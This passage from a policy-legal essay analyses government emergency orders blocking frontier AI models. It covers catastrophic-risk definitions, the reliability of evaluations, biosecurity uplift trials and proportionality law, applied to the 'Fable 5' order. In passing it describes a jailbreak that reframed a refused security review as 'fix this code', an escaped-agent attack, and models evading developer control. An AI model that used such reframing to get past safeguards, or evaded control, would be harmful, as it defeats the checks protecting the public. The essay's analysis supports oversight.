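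The Italian rule on ratification is a simple protection against a hasty decision by one official, but a weak one, because that official's colleagues ratify the order. The FAA's order had no expiry date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a block as long as the MAX grounding would need a provisional order, a final order and six renewals, with a fresh finding each time. These requirements would have given the FAA more paperwork, but they would not have forced the planes back into the air before Boeing had fixed them. An expiry date mainly constrains officials who can no longer justify a block.

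Publishing the conditions for lifting a block would also work for AI. Twelve days after the block began, the Garante told OpenAI and the public what had to change, and all of its demands concerned data protection. The FAA let outsiders comment on the proposed corrections to the MAX. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department could have published a requirement that a new filter block the technique in the Amazon report, without revealing the technique. Anthropic would then have had less reason to offer unrelated concessions.

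A targeted order should allow the developer to fix the model. The FAA issues permits for test flights, and an AI order could similarly let the developer's staff and independent evaluators keep running a blocked model. Lutnick's June letter did nearly the opposite by requiring Anthropic to get a licence before its own foreign employees could use Fable 5.

Officials also need to choose a restriction that the company can apply. The Garante restricted only the processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI could comply by blocking access from there, because companies can roughly determine where their users are. Lutnick's order took Fable 5 offline worldwide because companies cannot determine a user's citizenship in the same way.

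### Where the comparison breaks down

The aviation and medical regulators could count deaths or cases and compare them with the number of flights, patients or doses. AI regulators would have no such figures before a first catastrophe, so a law that required casualty figures before officials could block a model would keep them from preventing that catastrophe.

Near misses help officials estimate risk, as the battery fires on the 787 did. The attack on Hugging Face was a near miss for AI, but officials cannot infer from it how often an escaped agent would kill people. Evaluators can test how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but officials must then guess how many people would try to misuse it, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. The FDA's estimates for phenformin differed by a factor of 15 even though the agency had patient data. Estimates for an unprecedented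 attack would be much less certain.

Repairs to an AI model are also harder to verify than repairs to an aircraft. Once the FAA had found the common cause of the crashes, it could check that Boeing's new design removed it. But after a developer blocks one jailbreak, people will look for another. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report almost every time, but that is weak evidence that it would stop techniques nobody had yet discovered. If officials insisted on proof that no jailbreak remained, they would never let a model return.

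A grounding order also cannot stop people from using published weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted the processing of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot (Garante, 2026). The order could affect the companies' own service, but not the copies of DeepSeek's weights that people had already downloaded.

### Political pressure on regulators

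Londoño bases his fear of a politicised AI regulator partly on the FDA, which he argues has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. He considers the danger especially great for AI because models produce speech. The best reply, which he partly concedes, is that an established approval process must base decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that Congress can supervise the agency.

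Politicians played a large part in two of the cases here. Trump announced the grounding of the MAX, and only Califano could suspend phenformin. Outsiders could still examine the factual basis for both decisions, and people affected could go to court. This suggests that Congress does not need to keep politicians out of emergency orders, provided that it requires them to disclose their evidence.

But disclosure would protect AI developers less. Trump could not have fabricated the two plane crashes, and Califano's critics could recalculate his death rates. An official who wanted to punish an AI company could rely on a prediction from classified tests, and the company and the public might be unable to show that the prediction was wrong.

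## How a risk is found to be catastrophic

Officials who want to block an AI model usually have to act before it has hurt anyone, so they can't count past accidents as aviation regulators can. They need a legal definition of catastrophic risk and evidence that a particular model meets it. The American definitions specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe but are vague about how likely that harm must be.

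### What the definitions require

In the copy of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's House website, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. All the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not qualify. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

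- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is "not publicly available";
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of this wording matches California's S.B. 53, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic recommends a similar definition but also wants developers to test for automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. Trahan plans changes to the bill, but none that Lau and colleagues describe concerns this definition.

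California's law and the FRONTIER Act differ on cyber weapons. California's law covers "expert-level assistance" with the other four kinds of weapon but not with cyber weapons, and it covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. David Sacks feared that users could obtain something like a cyber weapon from Fable 5. California's definition probably wouldn't cover this, because a human would be directing the attack. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the attack could do enough damage.

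Neither text defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. Neither word sets a minimum probability, and how likely a risk should be to justify a block depends partly on what would be lost by blocking the model.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary of Commerce less than it seems to, because the FRONTIER Act requires only that the risk be "present or impending". The catastrophe itself can be far off. For example, a model that is already on sale and might help someone build a weapon in three years presents a risk today. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran asked whether serious harm was substantially likely to occur before the ordinary procedure ended. A court could read the FRONTIER Act the same way, but the text doesn't require it to.

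A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause. It would qualify if it solved a difficult step in making a weapon, but presumably not if it only corrected the spelling in a terrorist's emails. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill that became New York's RAISE Act used a narrower test that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 5% chance of killing thousands of people could be foreseeable and material without being probable.

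### Information that is already public

Both texts exclude information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A model that repeats a recipe from a textbook therefore does not create a catastrophic risk under either text. But a model can also find forty public papers, identify contradictions between them and coach a user through failed attempts. A court would then have to decide whether the papers were a "substantially similar form" of what the model provided, even though the coaching is not publicly available.

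The exclusion does not help a developer whose only defence is that rival chatbots give the same answers. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June. But the FRONTIER Act may still allow this defence, because it covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and this clause does not require officials to ignore other models. Help is arguably publicly available if anyone can download a model that provides it.

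Congress should decide whether a model's risk is judged against the risk from models already available. If it is, every developer can release models as dangerous as those the most reckless developer has already released. Otherwise, officials can block a model even when removing it would make nobody safer.

### The European definition

Systemic risk, the European term, is broader and has no minimum amount of harm. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* gives examples that range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. It also states that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, whereas the American definitions don't include reach. A widely used model could therefore pose a greater systemic risk than a more capable one with few users.

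Officials have not necessarily found a systemic-risk model to be dangerous. Under Article 51, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model is classified this way if technical tests show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The classification brings extra duties, but it is not enough by itself to justify mitigation measures under Article 93.

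### From a model to a catastrophe

Since officials have no catastrophe to examine, they have to reason from the model to the harm. They need to answer five questions:

1. Who could cause a catastrophe with the model, and how?
2. Can the model do its part of the work?
3. Would its safeguards stop it?
4. What does it add to the tools people already have?
5. How many people have the skill and the motive to use it this way?

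If the errors were independent, an official who was 80% confident in each of five answers would be only 33% confident that all five were right. But a wrong answer to one question doesn't show that the model is safe, because there may be another route to the same harm.

Evaluators can only test the threat scenarios they have thought of. Many of these scenarios start with a malicious user asking for help, but the attack on Hugging Face involved no such user.

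Capability tests can understate a model's ability if testers prompt it badly or give it poor tools, and overstate it if the questions were in its training data. Cyber tests are closer to the real task than computer-based biology tests are, because attacking a copy of a real system is much like attacking the system itself, while the real biology task happens in a laboratory. In the hearing transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Representative Andy Ogles said that finding a serious unknown flaw in widely used software had until recently taken skilled researchers months, and that frontier models were drastically shortening that time.

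Safeguard tests usually produce an average, which can hide what a determined user could do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine therefore gets through. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and many of the harmful requests surely could never cause a catastrophe. Beam's weights are also public, so users can retrain it until it stops refusing. Even long tests by experts can miss a weakness, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

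A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond existing tools, so it depends on what officials compare the model with. If they compare each model with the previous one, every increase may look harmless while the total grows. For example, if ten successive models each make an attacker 10% more effective, the attacker ends up 2.6 times as effective. Comparing every model with an internet search avoids this problem, but it measures the risk AI adds in general rather than how much risk officials would prevent by blocking a particular model.

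Estimates of who could exploit a model are the weakest part of assessing whether a risk is catastrophic. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Nobody knows how many people in any of these groups would want to start an epidemic.

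### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether a model's knowledge of biology turns into practical skill comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. At random, 77 participants were allowed to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well their safeguards worked.

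Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The team gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was largest for growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

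Too few people finished for this result to show that the models were useless, since chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

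After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also got further in almost every procedure. AI probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect is improbable for these users and models.

An official could not have used this result to justify blocking the models of mid-2025, and it would be wrong to use it to clear a model released in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But they were novices with only four hours of training with AI, and newer models and specialised biology tools may make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants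 back.

### More alarming results on a computer

AI helps novices far more with tasks on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, though the laboratory trial showed that accurate guidance does not ensure that a novice will succeed.

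*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can carry out multi-step tasks that combine biology and software, and finds that the leading ones match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote and ran a protocol that had a robot assemble DNA in a real laboratory. If robots take over the manual work, novices' lack of laboratory skill will protect the public less. But the DNA assembly was a single demonstration of a routine procedure, which is much easier than producing a dangerous virus.

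Many of the other studies are very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks since 2023, including two laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. In one trial, Claude Opus 4 reportedly improved results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. An earlier trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant improvement.

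An official who wanted to block a model could cite the study that found a factor of 4.16, while a developer who wanted to release it could cite the laboratory study that found a null result. The best reason for the government to publish its test methods in advance is that officials would then have to choose which kind of evidence counts before they know which side it favours.

Developers also have difficulty determining how dangerous their own models are. In August 2026, OpenAI stated that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capability. A company can reasonably add precautions to its own product on that basis, but the statement is too weak to justify a government order. As models improve, developers will be able to rule out less, and officials could use such statements against almost any frontier model.

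### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous. A test detects 90% of the dangerous ones but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. If officials test 1,000 models, the results look like this:

| Stage | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one positive result | 18 | 98 | 16% |
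| After two independent positive results | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The probability that a model is dangerous after one positive result is (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 16%. The test catches nine dangerous models out of ten, but safe models are so much more common that most positive results are false alarms, even though only 10% of safe models trigger one.

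A second positive result raises the probability to 62% only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If two evaluators use the same questions, the second will probably repeat any false alarm from the first. A useful second test would use a different method, such as a trial with human participants if the first test was a benchmark. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary for AI Security order another assessment of a very large developer's work to reproduce or validate a finding.

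Requiring two positive results also increases the number of dangerous models that officials miss, from 2 of the 20 with one test to almost 4. When an attack might be days away, officials may not have time to wait for a second test, which is a good argument for a short provisional order while evaluators run that test.

The assumption that 2% of models are dangerous is the least certain number in the example, because nobody has observed enough catastrophes to estimate it. If 10% were dangerous, a model with a single positive result would have a 50% probability of being dangerous. Two officials who assume different shares could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is probably dangerous.

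### How certain officials must be

Laws state the required degree of certainty in words. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules define it as information that supports a reasonable belief that something has happened. That is a lower standard than the one used in ordinary civil cases, which is more likely than not.

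In the Bayes example, one positive test would fall well short of the civil standard and two would meet it. But a strict standard of proof achieves little if the risk officials have to prove is loosely defined. The FRONTIER Act requires them to show only that a model presents a foreseeable and material risk, not that it is probably dangerous. A Secretary could argue that a 16% chance of a dangerous model is itself a material risk, and then prove with near certainty that the 16% figure is correct.

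Separate standards for facts and predictions would be better. Evaluators can repeat a test of whether a model writes working attack software or whether a jailbreak defeats its filter, so officials should have to show that such facts are more likely true than not. Evaluators can't test how many attackers there will be, so the law could require officials to state their estimate, its range and their reasons. A court or a later official could then compare it with the estimates for other models.

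### Who should make the finding

No candidate is well placed to answer all five questions. The ratings in the last column are judgements about what each candidate could realistically show, and no law prescribes them.

| Decision-maker | Best evidence | Main weakness | Realistic standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's capabilities, early on | Earns money from a release | Strong when it reports a danger, weak when it reports safety |
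| Independent evaluator | Capabilities and safeguards | Usually depends on developers for income | More likely than not, on technical facts |
| CAISI | Comparison of models from different companies | Small budget; part of the Commerce Department | More likely than not, on technical facts |
| Intelligence agencies | Attackers and their plans | Outsiders cannot check the evidence | Reasonable suspicion |
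| EU scientific panel | Expert judgement from outside the companies | Relies on the Commission for information | Reason to suspect |

Sexton considers CAISI and licensed private evaluators the two strongest candidates. CAISI would have easier access to classified information, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. Private evaluators might be quicker and harder for politicians to control. But the companies they assess would pay them, and they could end up approving everything.

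The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by putting the evaluator's licence at risk. The government must revoke the licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the evaluator identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the evaluator a reason to warn about everything, even though wanting to keep its client gives it a reason to stay silent. Fear of lawsuits will do little to make it more careful, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from claims over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

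Evaluators and the Secretary also apply different tests under the bill. Evaluators judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and they must refer it to the Secretary if it fails that test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary's finding involves no such weighing. An evaluator could conclude that a very useful model is worth its risk, and the Secretary could still block it on the same facts.

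Intelligence agencies know things about hostile governments and criminal groups that laboratory tests cannot reveal. But they are a poor choice to make the whole finding because outsiders cannot check their evidence, as with the classified cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. Under the more demanding standard Anthropic proposes for developers' risk reports, a reader with only public information should reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk. Officials could not always meet this standard without publishing instructions for an attack, but they could say which of the five questions rest on secret evidence and let independent evaluators confirm the answers to the rest.

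This suggests dividing the work. Evaluators or CAISI would determine what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, intelligence agencies would provide information about attackers, and a named official would make the finding and be accountable for it. In the Fable 5 case, Kessler's testimony left it unclear who had judged the risk.

### Why a developer might avoid testing

If a test result can lead the government to block a model, the developer has a reason to run fewer tests, run them late, or describe worrying results as inconclusive. Outsiders would rarely notice, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

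The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish the results of risk assessments they conduct under their own safety frameworks, so a developer that promises fewer assessments would have fewer results to publish. A licensed evaluator would judge whether the very largest companies' frameworks are good enough. Other large developers would only need an auditor to check whether they had followed their frameworks.

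AGORA's text of S.B. 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties for lying don't ensure that developers test for every danger, because a developer that never tested for one can honestly say it has found no evidence of it.

Representative Moran has proposed requiring developers to report certain dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act, whose incident reports would not cover a bad test result by itself. But because the seven days begin when a developer discovers a capability, the duty would give developers a reason not to look for them. It would work only if someone other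 than the developer decided which tests are compulsory.

Outsiders who find a weakness face a similar choice. Amazon's report helped bring about an order against a company in which Amazon was a major investor. The next investor or customer to discover a jailbreak may prefer to tell only the developer.

Congress could reduce these incentives by rewarding disclosure. The FRONTIER Act gives a company that reports a problem no better chance to fix it than one that hides it. Congress could guarantee a developer time for repairs before officials issue an order if the developer promptly reports a danger and restricts the model on its own. The public would lose little protection, because the developer would already have ended the dangerous access.

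## The legal test of proportionality, applied step by step

Officials who find that a model presents a catastrophic risk still have to justify the particular block they choose. A risk that justifies a new filter may not justify a worldwide shutdown. Courts in the European Union, Canada, Britain and many other places judge such choices by a test of proportionality, which consists of four questions:

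1. Legitimate aim: is the purpose important enough to justify a restriction?
2. Suitability: can the measure contribute to that purpose?
3. Necessity: would a less restrictive measure achieve the purpose about as well?
4. Fair balance: is the protection worth what people lose?

A measure has to pass every step. Courts usually take the questions in this order, so they weigh a measure's benefits against its burdens only after finding that it could work and that no milder measure would be enough.

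### How three courts have applied it

The classic European statement of the test is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), usually called Fedesa. The European Community had banned five hormones from livestock farming. An association of animal-health companies argued that the ban was unsuitable because it was unenforceable and would create a black market, unnecessary because information could calm consumers just as well, and unfairly balanced because the companies' losses were excessive. The judges rejected all three objections. They found that inspectors had other ways to enforce the ban, that allowing only some hormones would have required costly controls that might not work, and that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders.

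The companies lost partly because the judges did not examine the measure very closely. The treaty left agricultural policy to politicians, so the judges would annul a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The companies also claimed that science had shown the hormones were safe. The court declined to check, because national authorities disagreed about the danger and their disagreement was enough to let the legislators choose.

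Canada's test comes from Oakes (1986), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people caught with illegal drugs to prove they did not intend to sell them. Possessing a small amount is poor evidence of an intention to sell, so the law failed the suitability step, which Canadian courts call "rational connection".

Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* describes how courts use the test today. The government must show that its restriction is justified, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, and should bring evidence of why it did not choose a milder measure. But it may reject an alternative that would not achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". Where scientific evidence is inconclusive, reason and logic may be enough. According to Simon Fraser University, the judges began to relax the original demand to restrict rights "as little as possible"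 within months, in *Edwards Books*. Since 2012, Canadian courts have preferred a more flexible version of the analysis for individual decisions by officials, as opposed to laws, and a block on one model would be such a decision.

The British case is the most similar to a block on one company's model. In October 2009, the Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian commercial bank with alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The majority accepted the order's aim but found that comparable banks posed the same risk, so singling out one was arbitrary and out of proportion to anything the order could contribute to that aim. Ministers had also justified the order to Parliament on grounds that partly contradicted those they later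 gave in court. The dissenters would have given the Treasury more latitude and thought it had good reasons for leaving the other banks alone.

### Precaution when the evidence is incomplete

All three courts assumed that the government had some evidence of a danger. The precautionary principle, which developed mainly in environmental and health law, concerns how much evidence a government needs. In 1998, the European Union banned the antibiotic virginiamycin from animal feed because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, arguing that the authorities had misjudged the evidence and misapplied the precautionary principle. It lost on every point in 2002, according to the case database of UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme.

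The judges in *Pfizer Animal Health* set two limits that would suit AI well. Authorities do not need conclusive proof that a risk is real or of how serious it would be. But they can't act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture, according to the passages quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law. Before acting, they must assess how likely and how serious the harm would be. They may depart from their scientific advisers' conclusions, as they did with virginiamycin, if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

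A jailbreak that researchers have demonstrated is more than conjecture, but a developer's admission that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, such as OpenAI's in August, is probably still conjecture.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is guidance on how the Commission means to use the principle, and does not change the law. Officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and identifies the uncertainty at each stage. They should also examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting before they adopt a measure. Any measure should be proportionate, treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures in similar fields. Officials should review it as knowledge grows and decide who has to produce the missing evidence. The Commission accepts that a total ban is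 sometimes the only possible response, though not always a proportionate one. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that officials may decide, case by case, to require a producer to prove that its product is safe.

Precaution therefore lowers the amount of evidence that officials need about the danger. They still have to look for a milder measure.

The Commission's advice on review fits AI less well. It recommends keeping a precautionary measure for as long as the science is incomplete and the risk still looks too high. A few years of research may settle the question for an antibiotic, but nobody can prove that a model has no undiscovered jailbreaks, so a block on these terms might never end. A fixed expiry date is a better safeguard, because officials have to decide again even if the science has not changed.

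Some American proposals go too far in the other direction. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before they suspend a widely used model, and wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. The expiry date is sensible, but if the harm has to be under way, officials can act only after a catastrophe has begun. The Pfizer judges' standard of a real but unproven risk would be better.

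### What American courts ask instead

The US Bill of Rights has no general clause on when the government may limit a right, and American courts have no single test of proportionality. For most federal agency decisions, courts require reasoned decision-making, which means the agency must examine the relevant facts and explain how they led to its choice. Courts will overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

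This can come close to a necessity test. In 1981, American regulators dropped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court held that the regulators could not ignore the obvious alternative of requiring airbags without giving a reason, though it did not say that airbags were the right answer. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the court also found it unreasonable for the environmental regulator to decide that it should regulate power plants' emissions without considering the cost.

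An official can satisfy an American court by giving a sensible reason for rejecting a milder measure, even if the judge would have chosen it. The main exception is for certain constitutional rights. If the government restricts speech because of its content, it normally has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Restrictions unrelated to content must still fit their purpose, but less closely. Lawyers call both requirements "narrow tailoring". Whether either requirement applies to a block depends on how far the courts treat a model's answers, or people's access to them, as protected speech.

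Congress removed most of this protection for export controls. The 2018 act that Lutnick used against Fable 5 exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary court review of whether they were reasoned. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but it can't challenge the order just because the department overlooked a better option. The FRONTIER Act would let judges review final orders under the usual standard. The Secretary would then probably have to explain why an obvious narrower order was inadequate, as State Farm requires.

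### Fable 5: aim and suitability

Lutnick did not have to answer the four questions, but enough is public about the June order to try them on it.

Keeping foreign military-intelligence services from using a model for cyberattacks is clearly a legitimate aim, but it is less clear that this was the government's real aim. Canadian courts look for the government's actual purpose at the time and do not accept one adopted later. Lutnick cited military intelligence in his letter, Sacks spoke of something like a cyber weapon, and another official complained of Anthropic's recklessness. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort". That escalation was reasonable if officials wanted a dangerous weakness fixed, but the order fails the first step of the test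 if they wanted obedience for its own sake. A court would probably accept the security aim and look for signs of another motive in the order's design.

The suitability test is easy to pass. In Canada, a measure passes if it is reasonable to suppose that it may further its aim, and cutting off foreign users obviously might. But Anthropic's tests suggested that other models could give the same help, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A letter from the Commerce Department cannot stop Chinese intelligence from using that model. If the tests were right, the order mainly moved attackers to another product.

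The known details of the jailbreak also make the benefit look modest. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, cites an account by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She said that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code", and that the user then had to do several further steps by hand. According to the Cato Institute, she told The Wall Street Journal that such information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers.

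The Cato analysis also argues that like cases should be treated alike, so if advanced cyber skills justified the order, other laboratories should have received letters too. Very similar reasoning defeated the Treasury in Bank Mellat. Lutnick could reply that Fable 5 was the only model whose safeguards a credible partner had shown to fail. He could also cite Judge Corcoran, who let Califano act against phenformin before other drugs that might be as dangerous. That is a fair answer as long as the safeguards were meant to withhold something unusual. If GPT-5.5 gave users the same help, it hardly mattered that Fable 5's filter failed to withhold it.

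The order probably passes at suitability, though five British judges might have disagreed.

### Four alternatives to a shutdown

Officials had at least four milder options, or five if they combined them.

| Measure | Protection | Who would lose | Ready on 12 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the model safeguard | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's figures | Programmers whose harmless requests the filter stops | No, but by 1 July |
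| Disable cyber functions | Probably good, if it includes ordinary code repair | Programmers; other users keep the model | Possibly |
| Verified access | Depends on the quality of the checks | Anyone not yet approved | Only for a short list of known users |
| Short pause with an end date | Same as the order while it lasts | Everyone affected, for a fixed time | Yes |

Repairing the safeguard was the best long-term remedy, and it ended the dispute. But it would not have been enough on the first evening, because Anthropic took more than two weeks to train a new classifier. If the danger was as grave as Sacks claimed, officials could reasonably refuse to leave the weakness open that long.

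Disabling cyber functions could have served as a temporary measure. Anthropic now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and it might have done the same with every request involving code. A filter aimed only at requests about hacking would not have worked, because the user in the reported jailbreak asked for an ordinary repair. Programmers would have temporarily lost the new model for coding, but people could still have used it to translate or summarise documents. Nobody has published a test of this option, so it is unclear how quickly Anthropic could have set it up or how many requests it would have missed.

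Two weeks later, officials themselves accepted verified access for Mythos 5. Citizenship checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but Forrester warns that customers and resellers would have had to run them too. Admitting organisations that Anthropic already knew would have been easier than checking every user's nationality and would have targeted the danger better, since a trusted hospital in Canada is a smaller risk than an anonymous American.

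Officials could no longer delay the launch, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, but they could have limited how long the block lasted. One official said they had asked Anthropic to pause the release and it refused. If so, they tried a milder measure first, which helps their case.

But even after a refusal, Lutnick could have written a less restrictive letter. He could have made the licence requirement expire after 14 days unless he renewed it, promised to lift it as soon as a filter blocked the reported technique, and exempted Anthropic's own staff so they could work on the repair. Such a letter would have protected the public nearly as well during those two weeks. The department could also have left out Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and whose safeguards were not the subject of the Amazon report. No public evidence suggests that the partners and foreign employees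 whom Lutnick exempted two weeks later posed less risk by then.

The order therefore fails the necessity test on the public evidence, even if officials were right about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Urgency is a weak excuse for leaving out an end date and an exemption, because they take only a few sentences to write.

### The case for the order, and the case against it

If the order had passed the necessity test, fair balance would have depended on how serious the weakness was. The shutdown did less harm than it might have. Forrester thought it unlikely that business teams had suffered substantially, because few companies had yet built Fable 5 into their products. The judges in Fedesa accepted much heavier losses for traders. Losing a brand-new product for less than three weeks was a minor harm by comparison if foreign intelligence services could really have obtained a cyber weapon, but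 if they could have obtained only what rival models already offered, the order achieved almost nothing and took a useful tool away from defenders.

A supporter of the order can make a reasonable argument from this. Experts at a major investor in Anthropic reported that the safeguards had failed, even though the investor had a financial reason to keep quiet. Officials asked for a pause and were refused. They knew little about who was already exploiting the weakness, and waiting to find out could have done permanent damage. They could reverse the order with another letter, and did so once Anthropic had strengthened the filter. On this view, the situation called for precaution, and it would be unfair to judge officials who had hours to decide by what a think tank could work out in July.

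Opponents' best argument is that officials who wanted only to close a dangerous gap would not have needed most of what the order contained, even if they had to hurry. The order covered citizens of every foreign country because of a concern about a few of them. It also covered a second model that the report was not about, and the employees best placed to help. It gave no reasons, conditions or end date. The Atlantic Council adds that export controls normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, and that the department did not identify a prohibited use.

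The opponents have the better case on what is public. They would lose some of that advantage if the government had evidence of any of the following:

- tests in which Fable 5, with the jailbreak, helped an attacker much more than GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 did;
- signs that a foreign service was already using the technique, or that it could unlock far more than the Amazon researchers had reported;
- a record showing that officials had offered Anthropic a temporary restriction on coding requests, or something similar, and that it had refused.

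The tests would address the complaint that the order singled out Anthropic, and signs of active use would justify acting within hours. A record of narrower offers would do the most to help the order pass the necessity step, although it would not explain why the order has no end date. Other documents could hurt the government's case by showing that CAISI told Lutnick the safeguards were strong, as Anthropic says it found, or that officials discussed punishing the company. Either could make the order unlawful as well as badly drafted.

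### Does balancing hide judges' preferences?

Some legal philosophers think the fourth question has no proper answer. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing one value against another, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of unexamined habit. Rights normally prevail over ordinary policy goals, but he feared that a sufficiently attractive goal could outweigh a right once judges treated it as one value among many.

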